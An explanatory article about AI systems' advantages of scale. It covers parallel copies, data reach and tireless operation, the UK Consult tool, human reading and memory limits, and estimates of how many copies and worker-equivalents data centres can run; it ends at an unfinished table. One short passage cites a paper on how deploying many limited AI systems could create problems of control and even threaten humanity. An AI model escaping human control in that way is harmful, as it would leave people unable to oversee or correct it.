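# How AI systems act at scale: parallel copies, reach across data, and what this means for social risk and accountability

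## What does it mean for an AI system to have an advantage of scale?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has an advantage of scale over people when it gets through more work than they can because it can run as many copies, cover more material or keep working longer, whether or not it does any single piece of that work better. This is possible because a company that has trained an AI program can run thousands of copies at once in different places, each starting with everything the training produced. Researchers first discussed this advantage in hypothetical machine minds, but it now concerns working systems that sort letters, answer customers and write code. It matters to society because scale can multiply mistakes, intrusions into private life and unwanted paperwork as well as useful work.

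### One clerk, an office of clerks, many copies

According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), British ministries hold around 600 public consultations a year, in which anyone may comment on a planned policy, and some bring in more than 100,000 responses. The ministries then need to know what people said. Consult, a tool from the Incubator, a technical team inside the UK government, uses an AI program to find the common themes in the responses and mark which themes each response contains. Trials of the tool give rough figures for doing this work with and without it.

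*Consult*, a public record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology about the tool of the same name, describes a test in which two policy advisers each read 200 answers to each of three questions. They marked whether each answer was relevant, whether it was for or against the proposal, and which themes it raised. The sample took people six hours and Consult three minutes. If the six hours was one adviser's time for 600 answers, a single clerk working at that pace would need about 1,000 hours to read 100,000 answers, which is more than half a year of full-time work. Complaint letters would take longer, since many consultation answers are only a few dozen words long.

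An office finishes sooner by dividing the responses among its staff. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology, estimates that 30,000 responses take about 25 analysts three months. At that rate, 100,000 responses would take about 83 analysts the same time. This is far more labour per response than the lone clerk's pace implies. Part of the difference is work that the clerk's test left out: one response may answer a dozen or more questions, the analysts have to learn a common list of themes before they can split the reading, and someone has to write the report.

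An AI system can also run as many copies at once. The AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. At that rate, sorting 100,000 responses would take roughly four hours and cost about £480, before checking. Manual analysis, often by outside consultants, has cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, though that price probably covers more than sorting.

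Consult is fast because it splits the responses into batches and sends a prompt for each batch (an instruction with the text attached) without waiting for a reply to the previous one. In the first round of prompts, it marks each response as for or against the proposal. In the second, it lists the themes in each batch, and in the third, it merges those lists into a single short one. Civil servants edit and approve this list. In the last round, Consult goes back through every response and marks the themes that apply.

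### The basic terms

That version of Consult used GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI. A *model* is a trained program that turns an input, such as a letter, into an output, such as a list of themes. Its *weights*, a very large file of numbers, largely determine how it responds. *Training* is the process of repeatedly adjusting the weights against examples, and *inference* is the use of the finished model on new input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms in much the same way, and uses *compute* for the chips, software and data centres that both stages need. Compute also means the amount of calculation, which engineers often count in *FLOP*, or single arithmetic operations. Much of the economics of scale depends on the difference between the two stages, because the developer pays for a given training run once, however many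 letters the model later processes.

A language model processes and produces text as *tokens*. A token is about three quarters of an English word, according to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A 300-word letter is therefore about 400 tokens, and 100,000 such letters are about 40 million. A model can work with only a limited number of tokens in one request, so that many letters have to be processed in batches.

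A *copy* is one running instance of a model. When Consult is processing fifty prompts at once, it is using fifty copies with the same weights. An *agent* is a copy that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as web search or code. Bengio and colleagues add that it does so with little or no human oversight, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives nearly the same definition. Consult is not an agent in this sense, because its programmers fixed the sequence of steps in advance. A system that read a complaint, looked up the file and paid out compensation would be one. It would also be an *artificial actor*, an AI system whose outputs have effects in the world without a person carrying out each step. The term does not imply legal personhood or an inner life. Every such system has a *developer*, which builds the model (here OpenAI),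 and a *deployer*, which uses it on particular cases (here a ministry).

### Three advantages that can come apart

*Parallel action* means many copies acting at the same time, on separate cases or on parts of one task. This advantage isn't unique to AI, since an office of clerks has it over a single clerk. But adding a clerk requires a salary and some weeks for the clerk to get used to the work, while adding a copy requires hardware to run it. Unlike clerks, copies with the same weights also tend to interpret what they read in the same way. In one trial of Consult, two reviewers assigned exactly the same themes to an answer only 65% of the time.

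*Data reach* is the number and variety of sources that a system can read and combine for one purpose. The office's reach is limited. Its 83 analysts have read all the responses between them, but each has read only a small share, and the team usually draws up its list of themes from a subset. Consult draws up the list from all the responses. No single copy has read them all either, so Consult's reach comes from the whole arrangement of copies, batches and merged lists. With the right permissions, the same arrangement could combine each letter with the sender's earlier letters, tax record and medical file, which would raise questions of privacy as well as thoroughness.

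The third advantage is the *absence of biological limits*. A copy does not sleep, tire or need years of schooling. In DSIT's test, the two advisers made procedural slips on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping an answer or putting a label in the wrong place. Consult made none, though software fails in other ways, some of them worse. The advisers' slips are the kind people make in long, dull work, but tiredness may not be the cause.

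Number of copies, reach across data and endurance are separate advantages, though they are easy to confuse because a system like Consult has them all. One copy that watches a hospital's equipment logs through the night has endurance without numbers. A thousand copies that each answer one customer about one parcel have numbers but hardly any reach. A single copy with access to every register in a city has reach without numbers, so a limit on how many copies a deployer may run would not restrict it.

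### Scale without superior skill

An AI system can have an advantage of scale without any single copy being cleverer than a person. DSIT's test is useful evidence of this because GPT-4o was, if anything, a weaker reader than the human advisers. It agreed with a senior adviser's answers on themes 62% of the time, while the two advisers did so 70–73% of the time. It did about as well as people at judging whether a response was relevant and whether it was for or against. Yet Consult was 120 times faster on the sample and, by DSIT's estimate, 400 times cheaper.

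Later trials look better for the machine, and some of the improvement is softer than it looks. The UK government's announcement about the water review has Consult agreeing with one or both of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Those percentages measure different things, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. The F1 scores from the same trial make a fairer comparison. F1 combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted, and it runs from 0 to 1. If a reviewer ticks themes A and C and the tool ticks only A, the first share is 1/2, the second is 1, and the score is their harmonic mean:

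$$F_1 = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{1}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

On the water review Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

In the largest of these trials, on a reform of disability benefits, 125 people checked 87,738 answers. Consult scored 0.816 for agreement with a reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. But the reviewers saw the tool's labels before they decided, and it is easier to accept a label than to think of it unprompted. Agreement on a separate set of responses from a website campaign rose from below 0.5 in one phase of the review to about 0.86 in the next, so the score seems to depend a good deal on who is reviewing and how. The Department for Transport avoided the first problem by using blind comparison, alongside a live pilot, to test a similar tool that it built with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's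 *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* concludes that the tool is accurate. These results suggest that such tools sort answers about as well as a competent clerk, and that their advantage in speed and cost is far too large to come from any difference in skill.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the number of copies is a poor measure of ability, because useful work also depends on local information, tools and permissions, and the outputs of parallel copies may not be independent. Running a thousand copies of a mediocre reader increases the amount of reading done without improving its quality. Even so, they argue that fairly limited systems can create difficult problems of control once people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

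The distinction between scale and intelligence works well enough for a job like sorting letters, but it is not always clear, because more computation can produce better answers as well as more of them. Developers can use more compute at inference so that a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and Bengio and colleagues describe particularly large gains from this on complex problems in mathematics, software and science.

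### Where the idea comes from

In 1994, the economist Robin Hanson was already writing about workers who could be copied like files. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, by the researcher Kaj Sotala (2012), sorts the advantages a mind running on a computer would have over a human one into hardware advantages, self-improvement advantages and co-operative advantages. A fourth category, human handicaps, covers the biases and shortcuts that a machine might lack. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital intelligence in his book *Superintelligence*, five of hardware and five of software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage.

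Both men were thinking about machines that might surpass humanity altogether, and their lists mix points about quantity with points about intelligence and machines that rewrite themselves. The table regroups their points by the distinctions above.

| | Sotala | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel action | parallel computing power; copying; perfect co-operation | number of computing elements; duplication; shared goals among copies |
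| Data reach | communication at higher bandwidth | storage capacity; memory sharing; millions of added sensors |
| Absence of biological limits | no boredom or fatigue; ready-made skills passed between minds | no fatigue or ageing; new copies that need no upbringing |
| Intelligence or self-modification | better algorithms; new mental modules; freedom from human biases | ease of editing; new modules, senses and algorithms |
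| Raw speed | faster step-by-step processing | faster elements; faster internal signals |

Only the rows on scale are relevant here. Self-modification and superior reasoning raise different questions, and a system can have every advantage in the first three rows without either. Raw speed is a borderline case. It doesn't improve a copy's judgment, but it counts towards scale insofar as a faster copy gets through more letters in a day.

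Sotala still gives the clearest explanation of why software is easier to multiply than people. A human takes nine months to gestate and another two or three decades to become productive, and he cites estimates that raising an American child to eighteen costs $216,000 to $252,000. Copying a digital mind requires only access to hardware. He also notes that an organisation can do more work in parallel by adding people, but it cannot make any one line of thought run faster, and it loses efficiency as it grows.

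Some of the older points fit present systems less well. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that pool their memories every hour, so that each knows what any of them has learned. The copies behind Consult do not pool their memories. What a model reads during inference does not change its weights, so one copy's discovery reaches the others only if someone builds a shared store for it or trains the model again. Bostrom also expected a "copy clan" with a common goal to avoid the quarrels of human groups. Copies of today's models have no careers to protect, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that their coordination may still be unreliable and that the copies are likely to share the same weaknesses.

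The size of the advantage depends on what one measures. Consult is 400 times cheaper at labelling answers. For the Department for Transport's tool, *DfT aims to save up to 70% by using AI* (Huseyin, 2026) gives an estimated saving of 50–70% on the whole cost and time of a medium-sized consultation, which makes the full job only two or three times cheaper. Anyone can copy Consult's code, yet ministries are joining a waiting list because demand exceeds capacity (UK government, *Consult*, 2026), so something other than the code must be in short supply. The hardest question is who bears the consequences. DSIT records an unresolved legal concern about whether a consultation handled this way still gives every response a proper reading. If the shared list of themes leaves out a complaint, every copy will miss it in every letter, and the people who wrote those letters may never find out.

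## Which human limits do AI systems escape, and which limits do they have instead?

A person whose job is reading complaint letters can take in only so many words a minute, can keep only a few points in mind and has to stop work at the end of the day. An AI system escapes most of these limits but has others, such as a cap on how much text one copy can work with at a time. Psychologists have measured the human limits for more than a century and the figures are fairly stable, while those for AI systems change with each new model.

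### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the broadest estimate of human speed. It puts human behaviour at about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits per second is like choosing one of about a thousand possible actions (2 to the power of 10) every second.

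Typing is their main example. According to The New York Times (2024), Finnish researchers who analysed 136 million keystrokes found that people typed 51 words a minute on average, and that a small fraction reached 120 or more. Zheng and Meister take the fast typist. At five characters a word, 120 words a minute is ten keystrokes a second. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry almost 5 bits, but English is much more predictable than that. Anyone who sees "the next lett" can guess what follows. Zheng and Meister use a classic estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries only about 1 bit per character:

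$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

By the same sum, the average typist manages about 4.

The general method starts from the *entropy* of a person's possible actions in the next second, which measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do. If action $a_i$ has probability $p(a_i)$, the entropy is

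$$H(A) = -\sum_i p(a_i)\log_2 p(a_i)$$

From this, Zheng and Meister subtract the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context $C$, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far:

$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C)$$

The subtraction removes variation that doesn't affect the task, such as how hard the typist hits a key. When someone copies a manuscript without a mistake, the second term is zero, because an observer with the manuscript could predict every keystroke. Without a definite task, an observer could raise the rate at will by measuring the same finger movements in microns instead of centimetres.

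In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both researchers, Meister says that perception alone runs at about the same speed, so the fingers are not what slows people down. Their evidence includes a record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, in which the player inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who studied a string of ones and zeros for five minutes recalled 1,467 of them, or about 5 bits per second of study.

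The figure of 10 is rough, however. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second, for pressing the right key when a light flashes, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the usual range as 5 to 20. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister accept that 39 is too high, because it ignores much of the redundancy in language.

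The estimate of sensory input also depends on where it is measured. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, because the retina has already compressed the picture. Measuring at the nerve reduces the gap from a hundred million to one to ten million to one, which is still enormous, and nobody has a good explanation for it.

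Critics object more to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar point about the Rubik's cube. The measure counts the decision to turn a face of the cube but leaves out the grip, muscle control and corrections by touch needed to carry it out. Jiang also leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans that never reaches behaviour. Meister replies in Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that such unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he knows of no proven case.

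These objections matter a great deal when comparing a person with a robot that has to walk across a room, but less for office work, where the output is a decision or a piece of text. Even there, the limit of 10 bits per second is rarely what slows people down. In DSIT's test of Consult, an adviser spent about 36 seconds on each answer, if the six hours was one person's time. Marking relevance, stance and, say, ten possible themes takes twelve yes-or-no choices, which is at most 12 bits, or a third of a bit per second. The adviser spent the time reading the answer and deciding how to mark it.

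### Reading, memory and attention

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The older textbook figure was 300, but Brysbaert found that some of the tests behind it used easy or very short texts. At 238 words a minute, reading 100,000 letters of 300 words each would take one person about 2,100 hours, or a year of forty-hour weeks, not counting time to mark or answer them.

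Speed-reading courses can't raise reading speed much, because the eyes take in text in separate stops. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg. The eyes make about four stops a second and see seven or eight letters clearly at each. At seven letters a stop, that is 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words if each word takes six characters including the space. People who go through a text at more than 1,000 words a minute skip most of it and understand it poorly.

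*Working memory* is what a person can hold in mind while using it, such as the start of a long sentence while reading the end. For simple material, its capacity is about three or four items, according to research reviewed in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026). The psychologist George Miller had earlier suggested six or seven. Researchers still disagree about how to define the resource that runs out, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*.

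People group items into *chunks*. The letters I, B and M are one chunk to anyone who has heard of the company. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan describe an experiment in which participants could not silently repeat the words they had to remember. The participants recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or well-learned pairs, and longer lists did not change this. Experience therefore helps by making the chunks bigger. A clerk who has seen hundreds of cases of a late payment sent to an old address can think of the next one as a single familiar problem, while a newcomer has to keep track of each detail separately.

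People find it hard to attend to two tasks at once. In the standard experiment, two signals appear in quick succession, and each requires a fast response. The closer together the signals are, the longer the second response takes. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, the delay can be half a second or more even when the task is as simple as pressing a button, which would add about seven metres to a car's stopping distance at 30 miles an hour. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* sets out the usual explanation. A person perceives the signal, chooses a response and carries it out, but can choose a response for only one task at a time, so the second task has to wait. *Efficient multitasking* describes evidence that some work on the second task can continue during that wait, so this bottleneck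 may not be absolute, though nobody can properly read two letters at once.

### Fatigue, sleep and training

The evidence that people also make worse decisions as the day goes on is mixed. *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts* recounts the best-known study, in which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso looked at 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges and the order in which the judges made them. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

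*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a 2021 study of bank loans, summarizes two critiques of the design. The first is that the judges may have taken the cases in order of difficulty, which would make the late cases different from the early ones. The second is statistical and comes from a simulation in which approvals took longer than refusals. Suppose an approval takes ten minutes and a refusal five. A judge who has five minutes left before lunch and can guess from the file which cases will be quick will choose a likely refusal. Refusals then cluster at the end of the session even if the judge isn't tired. This could inflate the apparent effect of fatigue, though it does not prove that fatigue played no part.

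The bank study tried to avoid both problems. An electronic system assigned loan applications to credit officers, so officers could not choose the order, and the researchers checked whether applicants were riskier at some times of day than at others. They concluded that neither critique applied to their data and still found that fatigue had a cost. But *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, published in 2025, found no sign of it in healthcare, where decision fatigue has been much discussed. It also criticises the earlier literature because most studies analysed existing records without registering a prediction in advance, and because the idea of decision fatigue is vague enough to fit many patterns after the fact. A caseworker's judgment may well decline during a long afternoon, but it is not safe to assume that it declines as steeply as the parole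 study found.

The case for tireless software therefore rests more on the hours it can work than on any proven collapse in human judgment. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so staffing one desk day and night takes a little over four people, or in practice five with holidays and illness. A copy can work all 168 hours, apart from faults and maintenance.

Training makes a bigger difference, because people cannot pass on their skills by copying. Jiang gives the example of transferring a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. Even a perfect recording would not be enough, because the pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscle control, senses and past experience. A teacher can speed up learning, but each student still has to practise. Society therefore has to repeat Sotala's two or three decades of upbringing and education for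 every new worker, while a developer trains a model only once.

Models need much more material to learn from than people do. Someone who read for eight hours a day for sixty years at Brysbaert's average reading speed would get through about 2.5 billion words, while developers train large language models on trillions. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. People evidently learn a lot from little material. For example, a new clerk can often pick up a procedure from one demonstration.

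### Organisations as the human answer

People found ways round these limits long before computers. An office divides the reading among its staff, keeps files of what nobody could remember, covers the night with shifts, and can hire another clerk when an experienced one retires. A call centre with 500 staff can follow 500 conversations at once, although each person can follow only one. An AI system reads more than any person, but so does any large ministry, so it is often fairer to compare the system with an agency or a firm.

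That comparison includes costs that a lone worker doesn't have. Someone has to recruit the 83 analysts who would need three months to read 100,000 consultation responses, and explain the task to them. They form 3,403 possible pairs (83 × 82 ÷ 2), too many for everyone to talk to everyone, so the office needs managers. If each manager can supervise eight people, the office needs eleven managers, two people above them and a head, which adds fourteen salaries for people who don't read responses.

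If each response answers twelve questions, these analysts each process about 30 answers an hour, compared with about 100 for an adviser who spends 36 seconds on an answer. How the work is organised probably explains part of that gap. Despite the slower pace, the office is not perfectly consistent either, since the two expert groups in the water review disagreed on some answers.

An AI system still needs an organisation around it, so in practice the choice is usually between an office with the tool and one without it. A ministry that uses Consult still has to choose the questions, approve the list of themes and check the output, and the checking can become a heavy load. Copies that work together on one task also need coordination, sometimes a lot of it. This work is one reason the saving on a whole consultation is so much smaller than the saving on the labelling.

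### The limits of a single copy

Each copy has a *context window*, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Instructions, documents and the copy's own output must all fit in this window. GPT-4o, the model in the version of Consult that DSIT tested, has a window of 128,000 tokens, enough for about 300 letters of 400 tokens each. In 2026, several leading models have windows of about a million tokens, enough for 2,500 letters. A person would need more than 50 hours to read that much. But 2,500 is only a fortieth of the 100,000 letters, so no copy can consider them all at once.

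Text outside the window has no effect on a copy's answer unless other software puts it back in, in full or as a summary. A clerk who has forgotten the details of a letter, by contrast, may still have a feeling that something similar came in last month. Even within the window, models sometimes miss a detail in a long document that they would easily find in a short one. Programmers therefore often send smaller batches than the window allows, and accept that no copy will notice a pattern spread across several batches.

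Most language models write one token at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats with the longer text. A model can process the tokens of a prompt largely in parallel, but it has to write the tokens of its reply in order. Running a thousand copies can therefore produce a thousand replies in the time one copy takes to write one, without making any single reply a thousand times faster.

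This limits how far one copy can outpace one person. At 100 tokens a second, a reasonable speed for a commercial model, a copy writes about 75 words a second. Applying Zheng and Meister's calculation for the typist to that speed gives 375 bits per second, nearly forty times the human figure. That may overstate the copy's lead, because their measure counts only differences that matter to the task. If a copy writes two pages of intermediate reasoning to decide whether a letter is a complaint, the useful output is one bit. A single copy is thus perhaps tens of times faster than a person at writing. The much larger multiples come from running many copies in parallel, which requires scarce chips and electricity.

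Writing in sequence also means that an early mistake stays in the text and can lead later steps astray. This matters most for agents, which may take hundreds of steps over one job. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and any failure ruins the whole, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 99% per step, an agent would finish a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time:

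$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time, so a small gain in reliability makes much longer tasks practical.

The formula is too pessimistic for many real tasks because it assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. An agent that writes software can run the program, see that it fails and try again. In 2026, agents complete software jobs with hundreds of steps, which they could hardly do unless they caught many of their own errors. An agent deciding whether a letter-writer deserves compensation has no such test. If it misreads something at the third step, the error may remain in its final decision, even if that decision looks well reasoned.

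Long tasks are hard for people too. In DSIT's test, advisers made slips in 2.4% of responses. If slips occur at random, an adviser would complete a hundred responses without one only about 9% of the time. Organisations have a second person check important work, and deployers can similarly use tests or a second model. But a second copy of the same model may misread the letter in the same way.

The last limit is memory between sessions. Using a model does not change its weights, so each new session starts with an empty context window, and whatever a copy worked out yesterday about a difficult case is lost unless someone saved it. Many products now save notes from earlier sessions and add them to later prompts. These notes are useful, but like the notes one clerk leaves for the next shift, they contain only what the writer thought worth recording. A clerk who has spent a year in the job also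 has habits and hunches that were never written down. To give a model that kind of experience, a developer has to train it further, which takes more compute and affects every copy that uses the new weights.

The table compares a person, an organisation and an AI system, meaning one or more copies of a model and the software around them. The AI system's speeds and context window sizes are typical values for 2026 and will soon be out of date.

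| | Person | Organisation | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | about 238 words a minute | divides the text among its staff | up to about 750,000 words in one request; divides longer material among copies |
| Writing | 51 words a minute typed on average, 120 for a fast typist | many writers at once | about 4,500 words a minute per copy; many copies at once |
| Material in use at one time | three or four chunks | spread over people and files | what fits in each copy's context window |
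| Demanding tasks at one time | one | roughly one per member of staff | one line of text per copy; as many copies as the hardware can run |
| Working week | about 40 hours | 168 hours, with about five people per post | 168 hours, apart from faults and maintenance |
| Training | decades, again for each person | hires trained people and teaches them its procedures | once per model, shared by all copies |
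| Learning from the job | continuous | through staff, records and routines | saved notes; new weights only after more training |
| Cost of growing | cannot grow much | hiring, communication and supervision | chips, electricity, coordination and checking |
| Typical weakness | slips, and little time | misunderstandings and uneven standards | errors that carry through long tasks, often the same ones in every copy |

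## How many copies of one model can work at once, and what does each extra copy cost?

A company can run as many copies of a model as its chips can support. The largest developers in 2026 can probably run millions at once, and each extra copy costs its user a few dollars an hour. Both figures are rough and depend heavily on how much text each copy has to keep in its context.

### From one file to thousands of users

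Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the hardware and economics of AI. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through a typical case, in which Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

The operator first loads the weights into the rack's memory. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. That leaves more than 95% of the rack's 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory free for users' text.

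A request then goes through two stages. In the first, *prefill*, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store the intermediate results in a cache, so that they need not process the same text again. For 8,000 tokens of input, or about 6,000 words, this cache takes up some 280 megabytes. In the second stage, *decoding*, the model writes its reply one token at a time. For every token the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory again, which takes nearly a millisecond:

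$$\frac{500\ \text{GB}}{576{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 0.87\ \text{ms}$$

The calculation for one user's next token takes much less time than that, so a rack with a single user spends most of the decoding stage waiting for data. With *batching*, the rack reads the weights once and uses them to calculate the next token for every user in the batch, so one reading can produce a token for each of a hundred users. Each user has a separate cache, which keeps one person's letter out of another person's reply. The copies in a batch are therefore separate runs of the model that share one set of weights in memory.

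In Epoch's model, a batch of $B$ users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000 takes

$$t(B) = \max(869 + 0.5B,\ \ 1.5B)\ \text{ms}$$

The first expression is the time needed to move data. This is 869 milliseconds, almost all of it for reading the weights a thousand times, plus half a millisecond for each user's cache. The second is the time needed for calculation. Moving data and calculating can overlap, so the slower one determines the total time.

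| Users in the batch | Time for the whole batch | Rack time per user | Output of the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 ms | 870 ms | 1,150 tokens a second |
| 10 | 874 ms | 87 ms | 11,400 |
| 100 | 919 ms | 9.2 ms | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1.5 ms | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1.5 ms | 667,000 |

Serving one user is very expensive, but adding another costs almost nothing. Up to about 870 users, each extra user adds half a millisecond to a batch that would have taken most of a second anyway. Beyond that, the chips have no idle time left, so every extra user slows everyone down.

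Real racks perform worse than this. Epoch adjusted its model to fit 111 test runs and allowed for a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. Epoch then estimated about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. That would be enough for roughly 11,000 copies writing at once at 35 tokens a second each, which Epoch treats as the slowest speed users will accept.

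The same hardware can serve far fewer users when each request has more input. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, batching stops helping at about 130 users. Epoch estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, some 48,000 racks, could together generate 20 billion tokens a second for short requests. For requests with 128,000 tokens of input, sixteen times as many, they could generate only 500 million, a fortieth of the output. A deployer who wants every copy to read a whole case file will therefore get far fewer copies from the same chips.

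This matters more as agents replace chatbots, because an agent's instructions, documents and earlier steps accumulate in its context. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such long sessions now dominate commercial traffic. Caching avoids much of the extra computation. In the paper's benchmark, the system can reuse more than 95% of an agent's input from the previous step, so only the new part needs prefill.

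When a rack is full, the operator loads the same model onto another one and sends some of the users there. Separate requests don't need to exchange data, so twice as many racks can run about twice as many copies. The cost rises in steps. An extra copy on a half-empty rack uses a little more electricity, while the first copy that doesn't fit requires another rack of 72 chips.

At customer prices, a copy that writes 35 tokens a second without pausing would cost about $7.50 an hour with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $1.50 with Kimi K2.6. These estimates are based on the $300 a day that some Apple engineers may reportedly spend on tokens. Epoch calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, including 25 tokens of mostly cached input for each output token. At 35 tokens a second, a copy produces 126,000 an hour. The actual cost would be lower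 because agents are idle for part of the time while they wait for searches and programs to finish.

### How many workers is that?

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to express OpenAI's computing power as an equivalent number of human workers. It estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 produced in a day, then divided that by the number of tokens that correspond to one person's working day.

Epoch estimated the daily tokens in two ways, first from OpenAI's hardware and then from usage. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference (the H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), enough for around $10^{25}$ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, and each weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, the hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion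 tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which makes 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Software that other companies build on OpenAI's models might add another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates into a middle figure of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into working days is harder. One option is to count a person's thoughts as tokens. Epoch takes a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which over eight hours comes to about 240,000 tokens:

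$$\frac{19\ \text{trillion}}{240{,}000} \approx 80\ \text{million workers}$$

That assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. The other option avoids the assumption by looking at finished work. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, has software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on such a task, so eight hours' worth takes 800,000 to 8 million:

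$$\frac{19\ \text{trillion}}{8\ \text{million}} \approx 2.4\ \text{million} \qquad \frac{19\ \text{trillion}}{800{,}000} \approx 24\ \text{million}$$

Epoch's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The estimate applies only to tasks GPT-5 can do. It doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees, because most of them also do things that GPT-5 could not do with any number of tokens.

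An older method gives a much smaller answer. It divides the available compute by the compute of a human brain, which Epoch puts at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second:

$$\frac{10^{25}\ \text{FLOP per day}}{86{,}400\ \text{s} \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}} \approx 100{,}000$$

This is about a seventieth of 7 million. The brain figure is very uncertain. A more basic problem is that the method estimates how many brains a computer could imitate if imitating one took that much calculation, and a model that labels letters does not need to imitate a brain. The token method is better for estimating how much work the models can get through, even though its interval spans a factor of 750, because it starts from something they actually do.

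The weakness of Epoch's conversion is that tokens measure effort, not results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that the company's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI*. Spread over 21 working days, that usage would equal the work of between 600 and 20,000 people at Epoch's conversion rates. Much of the total is presumably text that agents read repeatedly, and nobody would expect it to replace thousands of workers.

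A worker-equivalent is also not the same as a copy. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second all day produces about 3 million tokens. If all 19 trillion tokens were output, producing them would have taken about 6 million copies running at once. That is close to Epoch's 7 million workers only by coincidence, since a different writing speed would change the number of copies but not the number of workers.

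### The same division with 2026 figures

By May 2026, according to Epoch's article on the compute crunch, Google was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View put the world total at about 5 billion. Both figures probably include input and output tokens. If users send eight tokens for each one they receive, as in Epoch's standard case, only a ninth of the total is output. Output tokens are the closest match to the tokens in the METR comparison.

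| | Output tokens a day | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 to 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
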